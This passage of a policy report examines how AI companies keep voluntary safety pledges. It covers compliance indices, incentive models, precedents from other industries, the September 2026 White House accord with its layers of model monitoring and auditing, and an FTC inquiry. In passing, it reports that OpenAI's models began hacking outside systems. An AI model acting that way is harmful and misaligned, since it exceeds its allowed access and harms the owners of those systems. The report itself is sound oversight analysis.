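| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
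| Mistral AI | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences in score. xAI scored 0.65, just short of 0.7, the value of a D-, and failed only because the institute rounded down. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of a C+, and the institute's report lists it as a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

A company can get an F on the index without breaking its Seoul commitments, because the index covers much that the Seoul text doesn't, such as whistleblowing policies, users' privacy and military work. Only three of the 37 indicators record whether a company takes part in the international pledges: the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the G7 reports. Alibaba, which never signed at Seoul, scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did.

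Even the Future of Life Institute's indicator on the Seoul commitments relies partly on what companies say about themselves. It lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", citing the company's own survey answer. The reviewers also gave some companies without a framework a little credit for signing relevant commitments. That makes the index less useful for testing whether signing leads to action, because signing alone can raise the score.

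Letting reviewers set their own weights has a similar drawback. They can give serious failings more weight, which a simple count of yeses doesn't allow. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't trace a domain grade back to the evidence as they can with the White House scores. The reviewers didn't always treat companies alike. They explicitly weighed military work only when they graded Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military use of their models.

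### Mistral's objection and the institute's own views

Mistral AI, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection has some merit. One indicator, for example, is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, and a company can hardly do that once anyone can download the weights. Outsiders can also test open models without asking permission, a benefit that an index based on company policies may undervalue.

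But open weights don't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish model weights, and all three scored higher. Open weights may explain part of the gap between Mistral's score and Anthropic's, but they don't explain why Mistral came last.

Another reason for caution is that the institute campaigns on the risks it grades, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. When the index appeared, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". These views probably influenced which subjects the index covers and how strictly the reviewers graded, though they don't make the evidence wrong. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a company could oppose the ban and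 still be completely open about its safety work.

The institute's emphasis on existential safety lowers companies' scores more than it affects which companies rank highest. Without that domain, where no company did better than a D+, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, which is a B-, and OpenAI's from 2.28 to about 2.4. The top four companies would stay in the same order.

### A review from before Bletchley

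Outsiders were scoring company policies before the first international summit. On 27 October 2023, leading AI companies published their safety policies at the request of the British technology secretary (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The UK government published its own paper on good practice the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues quickly compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in that paper.

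The researchers scored each company on 42 practices, giving two points if it clearly met the practice, one if it "maybe" did and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic came first with 82%, and Meta scored 48%. A company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would have scored 50%, so 82% isn't quite the share of practices Anthropic met, although the researchers described it that way.

The review scored the companies against a list that was published on the same day as their policies and that they had not promised to follow. It therefore measures how closely they matched a new standard, not whether they kept their promises. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called it a rapid review and invited criticism. They noted that Anthropic lost points on data controls because it seemed to have read a question about training data as covering only users' data. Meta lost most of its points on protecting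 model weights and preventing misuse, which the researchers linked to its policy of open release.

The review is still useful because it used a different standard from the two later studies, so readers can check whether the same companies score best in all three.

| Company | Match with British good practice, October 2023 | White House commitments (national), December 2024 | AI Safety Index, June 2026 |
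|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 75% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | Not graded |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | D+ |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than Meta every time, so their lead doesn't depend on one set of questions. But the columns don't show a trend. Meta's score may have risen from 48% to 67% only because the White House asked for things Meta was already doing.

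All three studies could also share a bias, because each depends heavily on what companies publish. A company with a large staff for writing policies and reports has an advantage in all of them. Their agreement is strong evidence about which companies document their safety work best, but weaker evidence about which are safest.

### What a zero means

Apple's score depends heavily on how assessors treat missing information. It got zero on 26 of the 30 White House indicators. Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence for 14 of those and judged the evidence for the other 12 insufficient. For instance, Apple had described red-teaming its models, but not which risks the tests covered.

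At least one of these judgments, Apple's zero for safety evaluations, is hard to follow, because the researchers noted that Apple had published some. Apple probably lost the mark for the same reason as Cohere and IBM, whose tests did not cover the most severe risks. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had more than 15.

There is a good argument for counting silence as failure. The companies chose to make a public promise, they control what they publish, and they could easily provide most of the evidence. Excusing silence would reward the companies that disclosed least. But except on the commitment to report publicly, a zero shows only that public evidence is lacking, not that the company broke its promise.

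Security is the hardest commitment to score, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three indicators on weights had been met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible. The Future of Life Institute left the protection of weights out of its index because companies disclose so little about it. Scoring it seems better, because leaving it out hides one of the commitments on which the public has the least evidence, as long as readers know that a zero can reflect a lack of disclosure rather than weak security.

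Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a company directly. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a blog post, describes a February 2024 check in which the author sent companies test reports of flaws to see whether their reporting channels worked. Most companies did so badly that one that merely listed a contact address and answered its messages would have ranked in the top five.

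Google and Nvidia got perfect scores in the blogger's check, but Wang and colleagues gave Google one mark out of two and Nvidia none for the White House commitment on reports from outsiders. Both results can be right, because the blogger checked whether a company handles reports well, while the White House indicators measure whether it offers bounties or prizes for them. Nvidia may have had an excellent reporting channel without paying for reports. The blogger's check is a better guide to whether a warning would reach the right people, but judging compliance with the promise as written requires the indicators.

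In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies that signed the White House commitments what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which largely agrees with their own results. Asking companies directly fills some of the gaps in what they publish, but their answers are still their own claims.

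### Marks that hide quality

A yes-or-no indicator gives the same score to the minimum acceptable effort and the best one. Cohere earned its mark for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public testing challenge. Anthropic took part in the same challenge and also worked with outside biosecurity experts, but received the same mark. Cohere earned another mark for describing its model's limitations because it listed the languages the model supports, which is a real limitation but does little to warn anyone about a dangerous model.

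The scorers also gave companies credit for a good step even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The scorers chose this rule because the White House had never defined what protecting children would require. The rule keeps the scoring consistent, but it lets a company earn a mark for one good step without having a good overall record.

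Some criteria hardly distinguish between companies. All 16 got a mark for joining a forum on AI safety because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. All 16 also reported what their models could do, which serves advertising as much as safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found the same problem in 2023, when every company met the criterion for doing research to advance AI safety. They suggested that the practice might be too vague.

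### Commitments that do not fit the company

The White House asked much the same of all 16 companies, although some of them barely develop models. The scoring is inconsistent about commitments that don't apply to a company. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no models that produce audio or images, but companies that largely don't develop models got zero for protecting model weights if they had published nothing about it.

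Eight companies each received four automatic marks for watermarking, 32 in total and an eighth of all marks awarded. Removing those marks and the questions they were given for lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Anthropic's score falls from 80% to 77%, and Cohere's from 43% to 35%. Marking those questions "not applicable" would have been fairer than either a pass or a failure.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments address this problem when they write the commitments, by tailoring each promise to a company or to its role in the supply chain. They cite a later American pledge against AI-generated sexual images, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms. The Seoul text does not distinguish between companies in this way, so a future study of it would have the same problem with companies such as Samsung, whose published framework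 covers AI that runs on phones.

### Would companies have acted anyway?

A high score shows that a company does what it promised, but not that the promise was the reason, because none of the three studies measures what companies would have done without a pledge. The White House study covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did. Some of the marks may therefore be for work that companies finished before they made any promise.

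Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they changed anything. That would help, but a company has an obvious reason to credit its own promise. An independent study could instead compare companies before and after they signed, using saved copies of their websites. It would need four things:

- **Several dates:** the same indicators, scored at regular intervals from at least a year before the pledge.
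- **Other companies:** similar developers that did not sign, or had not signed yet, to show how much the whole industry was changing.
- **Other practices:** safety measures that the pledge does not mention, to show whether signatories were improving generally.
- **Blind scoring:** scorers who don't know which companies had signed, or whether a document came from before or after the pledge.

The figures in the next table are invented, but they show how such a study would work.

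| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, promised practices | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Other companies, same practices | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Signatories, practices outside the pledge | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Other companies, practices outside the pledge | 25% | 39% | 14 points |

The existing studies would report only the 65%. Comparing signatories before and after the pledge would suggest that it raised their scores by 25 points. But other companies improved by 15 points without signing, which leaves 10. Signatories also improved by 4 points more than other companies on practices they hadn't promised, so they were probably becoming more careful, or more open, for some other reason. Subtracting those 4 points leaves an estimated effect of 6 points.

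Even this estimate could be wrong. The method assumes that, without the pledge, the gap in improvement between signatories and non-signatories would have been the same for promised practices as for others. A company may also have begun preparing while it was still negotiating, which would make the "before" score too high and the estimated effect too small. And signing may lead a company to describe an old practice for the first time, which would look like a change in conduct. To rule that out, the researchers would need dated internal records, such as one showing when a company first ran a particular test.

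Researchers also have few companies to compare, because most of the leading American developers signed the White House commitments within two months of one another. Apple didn't sign until July 2024, so it could serve as a comparison for the year after the first companies signed, but one company is not enough. Alibaba never signed, but it is subject to different laws. A study of so few companies would miss a small effect, though it could probably detect a large one.

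The Seoul deadline allows a simpler test with existing evidence. Eight of the twelve published frameworks appeared between September 2024 and March 2025, and METR's list had no new names in December. Companies acting at their own pace would be unlikely to cluster around the deadline like this, so the pledge probably affected at least the timing of publication. It can't explain every framework, because Magic seems to have published its own before signing.

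## Why companies sign: reputation and other motives

The rush to publish frameworks around the Paris summit suggests that the Seoul pledge influenced when companies acted, but it doesn't explain why they signed. No law required them to sign, and every promise places some burden on them. The motive matters because it affects which promises a company will keep. A company that signs to look responsible will probably keep the promises that people can see, but it is less likely to keep those that nobody can check than a company that believes in them.

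### Five motives and what each predicts

The most common explanation for why companies sign is reputation, though companies have several audiences that want different things. Business customers want a reliable supplier, officials want no surprises, and researchers who could easily find another job may leave an employer they consider reckless.

Companies may also sign to delay legislation or influence what it requires. According to a report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the seven companies that made the national White House pledge in July 2023 wanted to forestall or shape regulation by policing themselves, and to signal that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. The report described the rules as "largely the lowest common denominator", and each company could interpret them differently.

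Companies can sign for legal certainty only where a law already exists, as with the EU Code. Where safety work slows a company down, it has a reason to sign alongside its rivals, because it loses less ground if they accept the same burden. Some company leaders may also believe that AI is dangerous and that the commitments would help.

| Main motive | What companies should do | Evidence for | Evidence against |
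|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Keep visible promises and neglect hidden ones | They score much higher on public reporting than on security | OpenAI shelved a model because of its own internal tests |
| Delaying or shaping law | Sign when legislation is likely, and favour laws that match their own practices | The US government was drafting an executive order when companies signed in 2023 | Anthropic's chief executive called for binding rules in September 2026 |
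| Legal certainty | Sign where signing makes it easier to comply with a law | Eight Seoul signatories joined the EU Code in full | The same eight signed at Seoul, where signing had no legal benefit |
| Sharing costs | Sign when rivals do, and make promises depend on them | OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks make allowances for competitors | Both companies paused work in 2026 without waiting for rivals |
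| Conviction | Keep costly promises that nobody can check, and act before any pledge | Anthropic published its policy eight months before Seoul | Anthropic later dropped most of its obligation to pause |

None of this evidence is decisive, because most of it fits more than one motive. A company's call for binding rules suggests that it doesn't want to delay the law, but it may still want to shape it. OpenAI may have shelved its model out of conviction, or because another public incident would have harmed the company. Motives can also differ between departments of the same company.

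Companies' written warnings about danger are also weak evidence that they believe them. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic may well believe this, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

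### Which promises are worth keeping?

A simple model makes the reputation explanation more precise. Suppose a company's only reason to keep a promise is its reputation. It keeps the promise if doing so costs less than the expected loss from breaking it, which is the chance that outsiders notice the failure multiplied by the loss the company suffers if they do. The numbers in the next table are invented and could stand for millions of dollars.

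| Promise | Chance of notice | Loss if noticed | Expected loss | Cost of keeping it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Strong security that outsiders can't see | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 8 | No |
| The same security, with a narrow outside audit | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 8 | No |
| The same security, with a thorough outside audit | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 8 | Yes |

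The company publishes the document and neglects security, even though a security failure would hurt it four times as much. It would invest in security only if the chance of detection rose above 40% (8 ÷ 20). At a 10% chance of detection, it would invest only if the loss exceeded 80.

Measured compliance also appears to be higher on commitments that the public can see. In the study of the White House commitments, companies averaged 64% on public reporting but at most 23% on protecting model weights. Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments also published a safety framework.

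Other results fit the model less well. Companies averaged only 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, although such a scheme is public and fairly cheap. Eight Seoul signatories have not published a framework, even though a basic one would cost little. The model can explain these failures if few people would notice or care about them, which is plausible for a small developer that officials and journalists seldom ask about. But nobody has measured how much companies lose by failing to comply, so the model can be made to fit almost any result.

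The low security scores can't confirm the model either, because an assessor who relies on public documents can't tell companies that keep good security secret from companies that neglect it. Suppose two of ten companies guard their model weights well and publish the details, while the other eight publish nothing. The assessor gives the group 20% whether those eight guard their weights well or not.

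The model also leaves out what a company gains from security itself. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so it has a commercial reason to protect them. If this commercial benefit were worth 7 to the company, the total benefit of strong security would be 9 against a cost of 8, and the company would pay for it without an audit.

Failures that become known are better evidence. OpenAI's lack of monitoring before the Hugging Face attack was neglect rather than secrecy, but this example is a single case and doesn't concern the protection of weights.

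Staff can also reveal what outsiders can't see, so broken commitments are more likely to be noticed if staff feel free to speak. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In October, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Either way, the dismissals may make their former colleagues more cautious about speaking.

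### Evidence from chemicals, factories and treaties

Other industries have made voluntary promises for much longer. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that began after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American chemical trade association launched its version in 1989. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety management, but the association did not punish those that failed to do so.

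King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database. They adjusted for the toxicity of the chemicals and for each plant's size and sector. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

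One reply is that the programme may have pushed the whole industry to improve, including non-members, in which case comparing the two groups would miss that benefit. Another reply is that cutting emissions was only one of its aims. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied nearly 3,000 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. But in a companion paper, the same researchers estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

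The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm people who live nearby. A voluntary programme may therefore work best where failure would hurt the company anyway. If so, AI developers will probably try harder to prevent incidents that embarrass them than to reduce risks that fall mainly on others.

Potoski and Prakash compare voluntary programmes to clubs. A club gives its members a benefit that outsiders can't share, in this case a good reputation. Members that break the rules benefit too, so each member has an incentive to leave compliance to the others. If too many do so, the reputation becomes worthless, so the club needs some way to check its members.

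Potoski and Prakash tested this idea in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Facilities must pass an outside audit to join but don't have to publish the results. Among more than 3,000 American facilities, those with the certificate reduced their emissions more than those without it, even after allowing for past emissions and past compliance with the law. This suggests that outside audits can make a difference even when penalties are weak. But facilities chose whether to join, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

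The invented numbers also show why a club's founders might avoid strict checks. Without an audit, a company that publishes the document but neglects security spends 2 and expects to lose another 2, for a total of 4. If the gain in reputation is worth 6, it signs. With a thorough audit, it would have to spend 10 to keep both promises, so it stays out. Strict checks are worthwhile only if they make membership more valuable. If customers and governments trusted the audited pledge enough to make signing worth 12, the company would join and keep both promises.

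A high rate of compliance may mean little if an agreement doesn't ask for much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They argued that many treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so the fact that states keep most of their treaty promises doesn't show that enforcement hardly matters, as some scholars had inferred. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements usually create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

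Chayes and Chayes, whom they criticised, instead attributed most violations to unclear wording, limited capacity and the time it takes to change, and thought clearer rules and practical help would achieve more than punishment (*On Compliance*, 1993). This explanation fits some AI disputes, such as the one over when deployment begins. It fits Paragraph IV less well, because Anthropic understood what a promise to pause meant and chose to withdraw most of it.

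A study of oil tankers shows that companies can keep an expensive promise if inspectors can easily check whether they have. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994) compared two kinds of treaty rule against oil pollution. Tanker crews often ignored limits on oil discharges at sea, where hardly anyone was watching. But shipowners almost always installed the required equipment, such as separate tanks for ballast water, even though it cost them more. Inspectors could see the equipment in port, and governments could detain a ship that lacked it. The result supports the detection model, but it also supports Downs and colleagues' view that expensive promises need enforcement. Governments have no comparable power over an AI model whose developer has broken the Seoul commitments.

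The argument about depth fits the Seoul commitments less well, because 40% of signatories haven't kept even the fairly easy promise to publish a framework.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a national pledge, but all six companies that signed it had also signed at Seoul. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

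The 308-word accord sets out four layers of control. It has no deadlines, but the companies and the government agreed on some dates nine weeks later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What the accord describes | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
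| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't help anyone judge the auditor's quality. The companies also set no date for publishing the auditor's findings, and the reports go to the board under the accord.

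The accord's wording is weak in places. A former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only for meeting regularly to set standards. But the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include a closing statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, so an assessor could fairly treat the four layers as promises. The accord contains no penalty for breaking them, and Trump called it "morally binding".

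### Less than Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for

Two and a half weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for much more in an essay. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he wanted to slow the development of new models until safeguards could catch up, and thought the best way was to regulate every frontier developer in the United States. The law would require openness and third-party audits, and formally provide for evaluators working permanently inside each company. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

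Only the audits appear clearly in the accord. It does not mention slowing down or embedding evaluators, and none of its four layers requires publication. Its only statement on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord demands less than Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for, but the blog AI Central is wrong to say this of all six signatories. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called fears about AI a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A text that Nvidia and Anthropic could both sign was likely to be closer to Nvidia's position. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's phrase about the lowest common denominator fits this accord at least as well as it fits the 2023 pledge.

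Anthropic and OpenAI gave up nothing by signing, since they could still ask for a stricter law. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Amodei also had a reason to improve relations with the administration, which had been hostile to his company. thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* describes a private dinner between Amodei and Trump shortly before the signing as a chance to mend their relationship. If that was part of the motive, Anthropic's signature was meant mainly for the government.

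### A step towards law, or credit for existing practice?

On the favourable reading, the accord makes a later law easier to pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes many of the same principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation. Companies that have publicly called these measures critical to a safe future will find it harder to tell Congress they are unworkable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also sees the accord as a building block for regulation and likes its flexibility. thezvi, who usually wants much stricter rules, called the accord "nonzero Actual Progress".

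The critical reading is that the companies received public credit for what they were already doing. The blog AI Central asserts that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. It adds that if Congress eventually turned the four layers into law, the six companies would have written rules they already met, while smaller developers would have to pay to catch up.

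The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index contradicts part of this. The institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework. Unless these companies had acted since June, the second layer was new for xAI, and the third would require a real change at Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits, so the accord added little there. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the same text can be deep for one signatory and shallow for another.

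The companies' statements in October don't show that the accord changed much. OpenAI told the Associated Press it was embedding outside assessors and completing contracts with others, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Both had promised embedded evaluators before the accord existed. Meta pointed to new standards for its most capable models and to work on how its board is organised, which could be a response to the fourth layer. Google referred to a post in which its chief executive said the company already did appropriate testing. Nvidia and xAI did not answer.

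The accord may also delay a law, whatever the signatories intended. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump thinks the companies can monitor themselves without further regulation. A pledge can replace legislation if it satisfies the government, and this government opposed new rules before anyone signed. How the signatories act when Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act will be better evidence of their motives than the accord is. A company that wanted a step towards law should support the bill, or at least its audit provisions, while one that wanted to avoid a law could cite the accord as proof that Congress needn't act.

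Sharing costs is the motive that a voluntary accord serves least well. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings to set standards could raise competition concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Rivals that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law, even if their aim is safety. A company that wants everyone to slow down therefore has good reason to prefer a law to a pledge, which is consistent with what Amodei asked for in September.

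### Who chooses the auditor?

The external auditor is the accord's most important addition, because the first White House pledge had no outside check. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the 2023 commitments had specific guidelines for tests and reports that the new accord lacks. She is right about that, but companies wrote the reports under the 2023 commitments themselves.

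The value of an audit depends on who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the most serious risks, and still claim to have kept its promise. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method.

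The Cato Institute regards the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage because it avoids government licensing, which can be slow and can keep out new firms. Evidence from another industry supports Desai. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

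AI developers differ from factories in Gujarat, and a large audit firm has more reputation to lose. Even so, the experiment shows that an audit can fail because of who pays for it, and that changing how auditors are paid can help without government licensing. In the invented example, a narrow audit leaves the chance of notice at 0.2 and changes nothing, while a thorough one makes security worth the cost. The six signatories could choose a thorough audit by paying into a common fund, as the Brennan Center proposed for the Munich accord, and letting someone else assign the auditors.

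### Does ranking change conduct?

A public ranking is another way to make neglect more damaging to a company's reputation. Research on environmental ratings suggests that this can work. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) followed several hundred companies after a rating agency began to cover more of them. Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than those that received better ratings or none. The effect was stronger where improvement was cheap or the company had more to gain. Chatterji and Toffel could measure this because companies had to report emissions data to the government whether or not anyone rated them.

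Companies have responded to the AI Safety Index most clearly by answering its survey in greater numbers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered for the December 2025 edition, and Meta was among the five companies that answered in 2026. Executives would be unlikely to approve the staff time if they thought nobody read the results. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions.

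However, answering a survey takes little effort and is visible, so the reputation model would predict it even if nothing else changed. Answering can also raise a company's grade directly by giving reviewers evidence of practices it had never described in public. Meta's rise also reflects the fuller safety framework it published. But the institute notes that Meta and four other companies, including xAI, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The law may therefore explain the improvement better than the ranking does.

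xAI's record suggests that a ranking has little effect on a company that doesn't mind a low place. It fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute listed no progress for it at all.

While the institute was grading them, the leading companies also weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic still kept first place because its reports and research earned enough credit in other areas. Even a larger penalty in the ranking would probably have mattered less to the companies than the money they could lose by delaying new models for a long pause. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

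## What follows when a pledge is broken

The risk of a lawsuit may matter even to companies that don't mind a low ranking. No court will enforce the Seoul commitments themselves, but a company that ignores them may also have misled its customers or broken a law that now covers the same issues. The table lists the possible consequences from weakest to strongest, as of early December 2026.

| Consequence | Trigger | Who acts | Has it happened? |
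|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | A failure that outsiders can see | Politicians, campaigners, journalists | Yes, several times |
| Removal from the Seoul list | None defined | The British government, which keeps the list | No |
| Federal action for deception | A misleading claim that matters to customers | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Inquiry under way; no charges announced |
| State lawsuit for deception | Much the same | State attorneys general | Several states have sued OpenAI; no judgment reported |
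| Penalty for breaking a safety framework | Failing to publish or follow it | California's attorney general | Alleged, not proven |
| Orders and fines under the AI Act | Breach of the Act's duties | European Commission | Requests for information so far |

### Criticism and the list of signatories

The British and South Korean governments set no procedure for dealing with a company that breaks its Seoul commitments. Under the text, nobody is responsible for deciding that a signatory has failed, and there is no rule for removing one.

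The British government has not removed any signatory from its list, which still includes the eight companies without a framework for severe risks. If either government rebuked them, it did not affect their status as signatories.

Removing a company from the list of signatories would make the list more informative, but it would also release the company from its promise, which may be what a reluctant signatory wants. It would embarrass the governments too, since they had presented the number and variety of signatories as an achievement. A note beside each name, linking to the company's framework or recording that there is none, would take almost no effort and would not release the company from its promise.

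Criticism has had some effect when it came from people with a specific complaint. After 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, Google denied the accusation but named three of the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Australian government had convened none of the main pledges, but after it reacted angrily to the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologized and promised to notify victims immediately. In both cases the critics wanted something a company could supply within weeks. Criticism has not led any company to restore a promise to pause.

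### When a promise becomes a deceptive claim

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A pledge can fall under it without being a contract, because the test is whether the company gave its customers a false impression.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement of 1983. It must show three things:

- **A misleading claim:** the company said, implied or left out something in a way that was likely to mislead.
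- **A reasonable audience:** the claim would mislead customers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- **Materiality:** the claim was likely to affect a customer's decision, for instance whether to buy the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer lost money. It has applied this deception standard to broken promises. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

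For a first violation of section 5, the FTC can normally obtain an order but not a civil penalty. The large penalties come when a company breaks the order, as Facebook did. A company that overstated its safety work would therefore probably not pay much the first time, though it could spend years under supervision.

An AI safety pledge meets this test less easily than a privacy setting does. Facebook's users relied on the setting each time they posted. Few chatbot subscribers have heard of the Seoul commitments, so the FTC would struggle to show that a breach affected their choice. A bank that connects an AI agent to its systems is more likely to have read the developer's safety framework.

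A company may also make a sincere promise about the future and later change its mind. If it announces the change, customers are no longer under a false impression. Anthropic therefore faces much less risk under section 5 for publishing the revision to its pause policy than it would have faced for leaving the old policy on its website and ignoring it.

### The FTC inquiry

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, cites a report that the inquiry had already been under way for months. The FTC would not say whether it had found any violation.

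In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays an unnamed source's account that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The agency also reportedly planned to seek testimony from top executives and later send demands to other AI companies.

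The request for marketing materials is the best clue to what the FTC is considering. Incident records alone could support an unfairness case, which requires substantial harm that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. For a deception case, the agency needs to compare the records with what the companies told customers. Asking for both lets the FTC pursue either case, but it doesn't mean that the agency has found a false claim.

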